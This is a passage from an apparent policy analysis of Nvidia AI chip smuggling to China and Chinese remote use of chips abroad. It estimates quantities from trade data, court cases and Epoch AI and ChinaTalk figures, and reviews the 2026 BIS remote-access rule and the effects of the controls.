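In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the trade gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. But smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and if the Chinese records list those higher prices, the gap would equal only 90,000 to 120,000. Either way, it is at most about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling. The two figures are compatible because some of the largest alleged schemes ran through other countries, but the trade gap alone is not enough to establish a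 total that high.

Two countries' records can also differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record the destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Singapore who resells it to China, China may count it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. One country may classify a machine as a server and the other as computer parts. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but this usually adds only a few percent and can't explain a sixfold difference. Many servers contain no restricted chips, and Malaysia has a large electronics industry that makes servers without them.

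Comparing Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore with China's imports could show how much of the gap comes from resale through those places, but not whether the resale was legal. Value per kilogram would be a better test, because a server full of Blackwells costs many times as much as an ordinary server of the same weight.

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of them may have been sent on to China, but companies were also building large data centres in Malaysia that need the same servers, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to smuggling.

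### What public records show

C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for individual transactions. Its report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), identifies 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The report also identifies 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

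At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips. Adding the universities' purchases brings the total to about 500, or 0.1% of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in by the end of 2025. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and covered only six months of Chinese government records, so the count almost certainly understates the flow. The 0.1% can't be used as a detection rate, because smugglers have a strong incentive to keep the names of restricted chips out of the paperwork. The records are more useful for identifying buyers, and they support the American concern about military use better than any of the large estimates do.

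### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged several people at Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. The indictment alleges that they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary, and that the intermediary passed most of them on to China. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received the servers (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

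The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of servers reached China within two months in the spring of 2025. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they contained about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in Epoch AI's list. For the other servers, prosecutors argue that the intermediary could not have stored or used so many. Grunewald similarly argues that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

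The electricity argument makes it unlikely that all the servers were running in Thailand, though they could have been in storage or in a third country. Epoch AI's assumption that at least half of them reached China is therefore reasonable, but it is an inference from the charges, and prosecutors have proved in court few of the allegations in the twelve cases. In one of the smaller cases, Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s, or 0.6% of the computing power in the list, reached China. The head of Aperia has pleaded not guilty.

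### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 is the difference between the number of chips imported and the number found.

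Nvidia has since said that it visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, but Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

The estimate for the whole country depends heavily on who is right. In the simple calculation above, each H100e that Megaspeed smuggled adds 3.2 to the total, because the calculation also assumes undetected smuggling in proportion to it:

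| Megaspeed chips that reached China | Total smuggled, at 25% detection |
|---|---|
| None | 430,000 H100e |
| Half of the 50,000 | 610,000 H100e |
| All 50,000 | 780,000 H100e |

A full count of the chips in Megaspeed's warehouses by someone other than Nvidia would improve the estimate more than any number of small seizures.

Two anonymous sources who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the claim is accurate and most of the chips arrived before 2026, smuggling through 2025 was almost certainly well above 290,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

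### Jensen Huang's testimony

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted there was no evidence of chip smuggling. In November 2026, reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, led to hearings in Congress. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

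Huang also described how Nvidia came to distrust Megaspeed. During a site visit, Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. According to NPR's account of the hearing, Huang knew in 2024 of a government investigation into possible diversion by Megaspeed, but The Straits Times reports that he first heard in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips.

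Two days earlier, members of the House of Representatives had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia hadn't known (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026). By the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

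The testimony makes it harder to argue that reports of smuggling are mostly invented, since Nvidia had been the most prominent doubter. But it does little to show how many chips were smuggled. Nvidia sells through server makers and distributors, so it may not know how many of its chips reached China, and an admission that smuggling happens is consistent with a total of 50,000 chips or a million.

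### Signs from 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, and its customs officers have made two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October they found another 30, worth about $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts but did not name the final destination.

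If each of the 102 servers held eight Blackwells, the two seizures totaled about 2,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 averages more than 1,300 H100e smuggled per day, so at that rate smugglers could replace the seized chips in less than two days.

Chips from earlier shipments also continue to turn up in China. A server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, and its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, acknowledged that it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

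Prices suggest that smugglers can no longer keep up with demand. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and arrived within weeks. By the end of October 2026, the unofficial price of an H200 server in China had roughly tripled in a year. Supply may have fallen after investigators broke up several large schemes, or demand may have outgrown it. New licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries, which WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* dates to 16 November, should tighten supply further. But at these prices, smuggling is also far more profitable than it was in 2024.

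## Chips in third countries and remote use by Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully use almost any Nvidia chip that stayed abroad and belonged to someone else. For example, a Singaporean cloud company with no Chinese parent could rent out servers in Malaysia to a developer in Beijing, because Nvidia needed no licence to ship chips to such a buyer in Malaysia and BIS didn't regard the rental itself as an export. BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

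Neither customs data nor ownership data list chips that Chinese companies rent in third countries under China, so both understate the computing power these companies use. If a Chinese company rents from an American hyperscaler, the ownership data count the chips as American.

It can also be hard to tell whether a Chinese company owns chips or rents them. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of smuggling, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald says this looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had been Chinese, every shipment to it would have needed a licence.

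Chinese companies have also bought chips for their own subsidiaries abroad. BIS has required licences for such sales since November 2023, but after it stopped enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that the November 2023 requirement did. A chip industry source quoted by The Jakarta Post (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime. Epoch AI's ownership figure for China may miss them, because it counts only the Nvidia chips sold openly in mainland China.

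### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100e in overseas data centres at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, report this projection and an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

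Grunewald estimated on 11 November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. Here China's total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use, so the share is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{smuggled} + \text{rented abroad}}{\text{made in China or bought lawfully} + \text{smuggled} + \text{rented abroad}}$$

Other published estimates can serve as a check. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 of those were smuggled. Subtracting the smuggled chips, then adding Huawei's 2026 output and the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered the mainland, gives about 2.2 million H100e from domestic production and lawful purchases by the end of 2026. The table adds the 1 million rented abroad and shows totals for different numbers of smuggled chips.

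| Smuggled chips | H100e smuggled | Smuggled and rented share |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 | 290,000 | 37% |
| Epoch AI's median for 2025 | 660,000 | 43% |
| The median plus another year at the 2025 rate | 1.14 million | 49% |
| High end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 | 1.6 million | 54% |

"Almost half" is therefore reasonable if smuggling continued at about the same rate in 2026. If it slowed sharply, the share would be closer to two fifths. The range in the table is too narrow because the rented computing power is also uncertain. Wang's 30% implies 1.2 million to 1.4 million H100e, depending on how many chips smugglers brought in during 2026.

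Chinese companies also use rented computing power abroad for different purposes than computing power in China. ByteDance, for example, needs chips abroad to serve TikTok's users there, and those chips may do little for AI development in China. A company can also reserve more capacity than it uses.

On the other hand, combining the two routes removes one source of error. An estimate of smuggling depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's 50,000 disputed chips are in China or in a Malaysian warehouse, but the combined total is the same if Chinese customers use them either way.

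*No Red Flags*, from SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives a much higher figure for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. With the usual allowance for other server equipment, that would be about 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or about 1.9 million if they were all Blackwells. But the total may include H20s, which Nvidia sold legally before Washington restricted them. China's 1.5 million H20s alone would draw about 1 gigawatt, so the SemiAnalysis figure can't simply replace Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

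### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control where chips went before they reached a cloud company that might rent them out. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, divided the world into three groups. Close allies such as Britain and Japan could import advanced chips fairly freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Every other country had a default limit of 790 million TPP, which equals:

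$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832\ \text{per H100}} \approx 50{,}000\ \text{H100s}$$

The same allowance would cover only about 14,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Megaspeed, a cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, which would have used up the default limits of several countries.

The rule also covered remote access in some cases. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, recipients of certain shipments had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the group of allies, and renting out access to them counted as a transfer. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive this promise before the chips shipped.

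The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected to the whole approach. SIA (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that its quotas applied regardless of the chips' intended use or the size of the cluster. The quotas also covered consumer products and older chips already in use around the world. A national limit was a crude way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. It could have blocked a Polish university's order while leaving a Malaysian data centre free to rent out everything below the limit.

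BIS had delayed compliance to give companies time to study the new requirements, most of which would have applied from 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of it, including its controls on the weights of advanced AI models.

### Chips for the Gulf states

The Trump administration replaced national quotas with individual deals, most visibly in the Gulf. In the week his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump visited the region and announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The press reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

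At the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the planned 5 gigawatts could power more than 6 million H100 equivalents, over a hundred times the Diffusion Rule's default national limit.

The first large approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company's allowance is still about two and a half times the old limit for a whole country. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

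Much less is known about deliveries. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, and an approval doesn't show that the chips arrived, as happened with the H200s approved for China. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that it could ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Based on the A100's TPP, that is about 7,000 H100e in place and another 19,000 approved.

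In July 2026 BIS announced that the Commerce Department was easing export controls for the Emirates. Chips in the Gulf still raise questions about who will use them and whether they are safe there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

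BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its two main parts cover the customers of a data centre and the country where the chips are going.

Under the first part, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will serve Chinese customers on a large scale. The test covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones:

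| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 215 |

That is roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DeepSeek reportedly trained its earlier models on a few thousand H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, so even a cluster several times smaller would need a licence under the threshold.

Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator could therefore try to stay under the limit by serving Chinese customers from many small, separate sites. This would work better for running models than for training them. A chatbot can answer each user from a different site, but the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

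The licence requirement also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips for local businesses would need a licence before renting a large cluster to Alibaba, even if someone else had imported the chips. Mixing American chips with foreign parts in a server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule sets no minimum share of American content.

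The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so the restriction is not a complete ban. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos, are exempt. This distinction may be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this part if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one even if it has no Chinese customers. Microsoft would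 still need a licence to serve Chinese companies there above the threshold.

BIS also warned that if countries tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from them, demand more export licences or put companies on the Entity List. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by TSMC and other foreign factories.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording leaves their legal position somewhat unclear, because BIS's authority covers exports, and a data centre that keeps renting out chips it already has is not obviously exporting anything. Wiley notes that the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's older position on cloud computing. The rule is also written in terms of exports, reexports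 and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

Congress could settle some of these questions. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote access to restricted technology, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), but it is not yet law.

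The rule's strictness in practice will depend on the licences BIS grants. The Commerce Department does not seem to have wanted the rule. Its own press release included an unusual note attributing the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way.

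### Early effects on Chinese companies and data centre builders

Chinese companies had been hurrying to secure overseas capacity before the rule came out, and they issued warnings within days of its release. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to advanced computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres.

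Lenders and suppliers have reacted too. Bankers stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The loan would buy roughly 10,000 B300s at their usual price, more than forty times the number allowed without a licence. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips had stopped shipping to South-East Asian buyers.

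Ho expects Chinese companies to compete fiercely for computing power at home. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have their own data centres, but start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. The rule may therefore strengthen the largest Chinese AI companies relative to smaller ones, even if it slows them all down.

This evidence shows what companies expect, but it doesn't show that they have lost computing power. Existing rentals can continue until February, and executives have reason to blame Washington for delays that might have happened anyway. Stronger evidence of a loss would be rental contracts ending in February, or Chinese companies releasing noticeably fewer large models in the following year.

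### How Nvidia checks its cloud customers

In early November, Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Under that cap, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, while the government's threshold two weeks later was about 760.

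On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would apply the new remote access rules worldwide. Non-American "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia's staff will continue to visit customers' sites. The company is also hiring a chief compliance officer and setting up a national security team, and it supports legislation to give the new rules a firmer legal basis.

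The tool covers just over 100,000 data centre chips so far. Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so even if all the monitored chips are from those generations, they make up less than 2% of that total. Requiring neoclouds to use the tool should raise this share, but American hyperscalers, which own most of the chips, don't have to use it.

Fleet Intelligence can help detect smuggling, for example by showing that a server meant for Johor is in Shenzhen, but it can't show who is renting the server. Nvidia is reportedly addressing that by asking neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to The Information and notes that Nvidia has not published the requirement. These lists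 can still miss the actual user. If a Chinese developer rents through a new company in Dubai, the neocloud has to find out who is behind that company, and it risks losing a customer if it investigates closely.

### The case for restricting rentals, and its costs

The main argument for the rule is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants its controls on remote use to match those on physical shipments, because a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful in China as one trained there. Without the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to gain 1.8 million H100e abroad during 2027, at least twice what Huawei will probably make in 2026. Restricting chip shipments to China while still allowing remote use would have made less and less sense.

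There is a reasonable argument for tolerating some rentals, though. The US can still put pressure on the owner of a chip in Malaysia, and the owner can quickly cut off a customer. Neither is possible once a chip has been smuggled into Shenzhen. If Chinese companies can no longer rent, they will pay smugglers even more, and a Malaysian owner who has lost its best customers will be more tempted to sell its servers. The licence requirement for the five countries may limit this for new chips, but customs officers would have to stop the servers already there from being smuggled out.

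At current prices, the 1.8 million H100e would be roughly $30 billion to $40 billion worth of B300s. Nvidia would lose much less than that in sales, because it still has more orders than chips and can sell most of them to other customers. Data centre owners in Malaysia and Thailand who borrowed to build for Chinese tenants are hurt more. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose more sales too.

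Partner countries have a stronger complaint. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales for a server company with a hub in Malaysia, worries about "vilifying an entire region" and says honest customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that he still supports additional safeguards to screen out bad actors. The exemption for American companies makes the grievance worse because it gives them an advantage over local cloud companies that has little to do with whether either serves China. BIS could reduce the damage by quickly approving customers with no Chinese business.

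Jensen Huang objects that American companies have to compete abroad to hold back Chinese rivals. If Malaysia or Brazil can't rely on Nvidia, it may turn to Huawei. For now, Huawei has few chips to sell them. Replacing the 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad would take more than Huawei's entire 2026 output, and customers in China already wait over a year for its latest chips. Foreign buyers also risk breaking American law if they use Ascends, according to BIS's 2025 guidance. The objection will be stronger if Chinese memory production grows enough for Huawei to have chips to spare, and by then some countries may have spent years looking for an alternative to American suppliers.

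Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares strict enforcement with an approach in which Washington would trade access to chips for concessions from China, and considers a middle path more likely than either. The November rule allows for a middle path because BIS can either approve or refuse a rental. Chinese companies and the firms they rent from will learn which BIS prefers when it decides the first applications, probably before the February deadline.

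## How to measure the effect of the controls

Researchers can estimate how much computing power Chinese companies have by adding up what they get from domestic factories, lawful imports, smugglers and data centres abroad. To measure what the controls changed, researchers also need to estimate how much these companies would have had without the controls. The result also depends on whether the aim is a smaller stock of chips, weaker models, less military use or fewer sales of AI services abroad.

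### Adding up China's computing power

At the end of a period *t*, the computing power available to Chinese companies is:

$$U_t = (1-\delta)\,S_{t-1} + D_t + L_t + M_t + R_t$$

S is the stock of chips in China at the end of the previous period, and δ is the share of it that has since gone out of service. D, L and M are the chips that China produced, bought lawfully and smuggled in during the period. R is the computing power that Chinese companies are renting abroad at the end of the period. Rented chips are not added to the stock, so that the same chips aren't counted again each period.

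ChinaTalk has estimated every term as of about the end of 2025. Its figures for the first three routes are cumulative totals since the first purchases.

| Route | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought lawfully from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
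| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The domestic figure includes about 200,000 H100e from nine designers other than Huawei, led by Alibaba's T-Head. Using Epoch AI's higher median estimate of smuggling (660,000 H100e) raises the total to about 3 million.

ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is the least certain. It comes from a simulation that assigns a range to each known group of data centres. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The simulation then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to reach about 1 million H100e abroad only at the end of 2026.

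The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates had large errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million H100e. Some errors may offset each other, as with Megaspeed's disputed chips.

A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right within an order of magnitude. A reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or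 about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

Like Epoch AI, ChinaTalk doesn't subtract retired chips, but subtracting all the A100s China bought between 2020 and 2022 would lower the total by only about 2%.

Idle chips matter more. Media reports in early 2025 suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on chips abroad, because data takes longer to travel over long distances. That seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. A reader's comment raises a more plausible obstacle, China's restrictions on sending user data abroad.

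### A forecast for 2026

Forecasts can test how well anyone understands these flows. Grunewald forecast 320,000 B300-equivalents for 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. In November, Grunewald estimated that roughly 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, and a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast, so those chips equal about 18,000 B300s, or about an eighth of the interval's lower bound.

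Nvidia sold about 42,000 B300-equivalents of licensed chips in the autumn, including some that stayed outside the mainland. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add roughly 210,000 over the year. The forecast was therefore far too high for licensed chips alone, but the total for all Nvidia chips entering China would fall within its range.

If Beijing had admitted the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the licensed chips alone would have totaled about 280,000 B300-equivalents. The largest error was probably about Chinese policy, which a model of American licensing would not include.

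### Why a low share proves little

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have access to about 14% of the world's computing power. That is a small share for the world's second-largest economy, but the export controls are not necessarily the reason. Japan and Germany can buy almost any chip they want, and they have much less computing power than China. Excluding the United States and China, all countries combined received only about 18% of the computing power delivered since 2022.

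A country's share also depends on what other countries buy. Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese companies had doubled their purchases while American ones tripled theirs, China's share would have fallen even without export controls. It could also have stayed constant under effective controls if Chinese demand had been growing unusually fast. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with what would have happened without the controls.

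### A simple counterfactual

One such comparison uses the period when Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, which had nearly as much computing power as its best chips. China then accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. The table applies that share to Nvidia's computing revenue in the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year, from February to October 2025. The revenue for each quarter is calculated from Epoch AI's total of $111 billion and the figures in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call puts H20 sales in the last of these quarters at only about $50 million.

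| Quarter ending | Nvidia's computing revenue | 19% of it | H20 sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $34.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | $33.8 billion | $6.4 billion | none |
| October 2025 | $43.1 billion | $8.2 billion | about $0.05 billion |
| Total | $111 billion | $21.1 billion | about $4.65 billion |

China spent a little over a fifth of the $21.1 billion that its old share implies. The proportional loss of computing power was much larger, because the H20 is so weak. China's 400,000 H20s had the computing power of 60,000 H100s. For $21.1 billion, it could have bought about 820,000 H200s at the average 2025 price, or 570,000 B200s with the power of 1.4 million H100s. That would have been 14 to 24 times as much computing power as it got.

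The 19% is only one possible baseline. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls, and that the special chips for China averaged around 15% of sales while they were legal to export.

| Assumed Chinese share | If all H200s | If all B200s | Multiple of actual purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430,000 H100e | 750,000 H100e | 7–12 |
| 15% | 650,000 H100e | 1.1 million H100e | 11–19 |
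| 19% | 820,000 H100e | 1.4 million H100e | 14–24 |

Even with the lowest baseline and the older chip, China would have bought seven times as much computing power from Nvidia as it did.

### Why the calculation is only illustrative

The A800 and H800 period is a poor baseline for estimating what would have happened without controls, because the controls had already begun. Chinese companies may have bought less because of the chips' slower links, or more because they expected the rules to tighten. American spending also surged afterwards, so without controls China's share in 2025 would probably have been below 19%.

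Supply was also scarce. VectorShift reports that cloud companies had sold all their capacity and that Nvidia's installed chips were fully in use. More chips for China would therefore have meant fewer for other buyers, at least at first. The calculation allows for this by keeping Nvidia's total revenue fixed, but it assumes that Chinese buyers would have kept their place in the queue for chips while competing with Microsoft and Meta.

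The effect of American controls is hardest to separate from that of Beijing's own restrictions. About half of the $16.4 billion shortfall comes from the quarter that ended in October, when Washington was willing to license the H20. By then Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and of the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, according to IFP. That quarter's loss therefore can't be attributed to American controls alone, but they may have contributed to it. The H20 existed only because of the controls, and Beijing might have treated an unrestricted B200 differently.

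The calculation also leaves out the controls on manufacturing. Without them, Huawei could have kept ordering dies from TSMC and SMIC could have bought better machines, so China would have had more domestic chips as well. The $16.4 billion of lost Nvidia sales could therefore underestimate the effect of the controls as a whole.

### How smuggling and memory change the verdict

Smuggled chips partly made up for the lost purchases, and few people would have smuggled them if they could have bought them openly. The next table compares smuggling with the gap between actual purchases and the 19% baseline. It assumes that the proportion of smuggled chips that arrived in 2025 was the same as in Epoch AI's central estimate, and counts nine months of that year.

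| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Of which February to October 2025 | Part of the gap filled, if B200s | Part of the gap filled, if H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 160,000 H100e | 12% | 21% |
| 660,000 H100e | 360,000 H100e | 26% | 47% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 870,000 H100e | 64% | 114% |

At the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the controls deprived China of most of the computing power it would have bought from Nvidia. At the high end, smugglers may have replaced all of it, although buyers paid more and got no support from Nvidia. A better estimate of smuggling would make more difference than any refinement of the 19%.

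The gap shrinks even more when chips are compared by memory bandwidth. An H20 moves 4 terabytes a second, an H200 4.8 and a B200 8. The chips China could have bought for $21.1 billion would have had only about 2.5 to 3 times the total bandwidth of the chips it did buy. Nearly all of that difference comes from the two quarters without H20 sales. While China could still buy H20s, it got 60% to 90% more bandwidth per dollar than customers who bought B200s or H200s.

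### Following the H20 decision quarter by quarter

A stronger design would look for a sudden change when the rules changed. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 is the best candidate, because it came abruptly and stopped sales almost completely. American spending and overall AI demand change more slowly, so they can't explain a fall in H20 sales from $4.6 billion to nothing in one quarter. The cleanest window is short, from the April decision until Beijing began discouraging purchases that summer.

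The quarter before the window was unusual, however, because Chinese companies had rushed to order H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Part of the decline may therefore have been a return to normal. A study would need data from several earlier quarters to estimate the trend.

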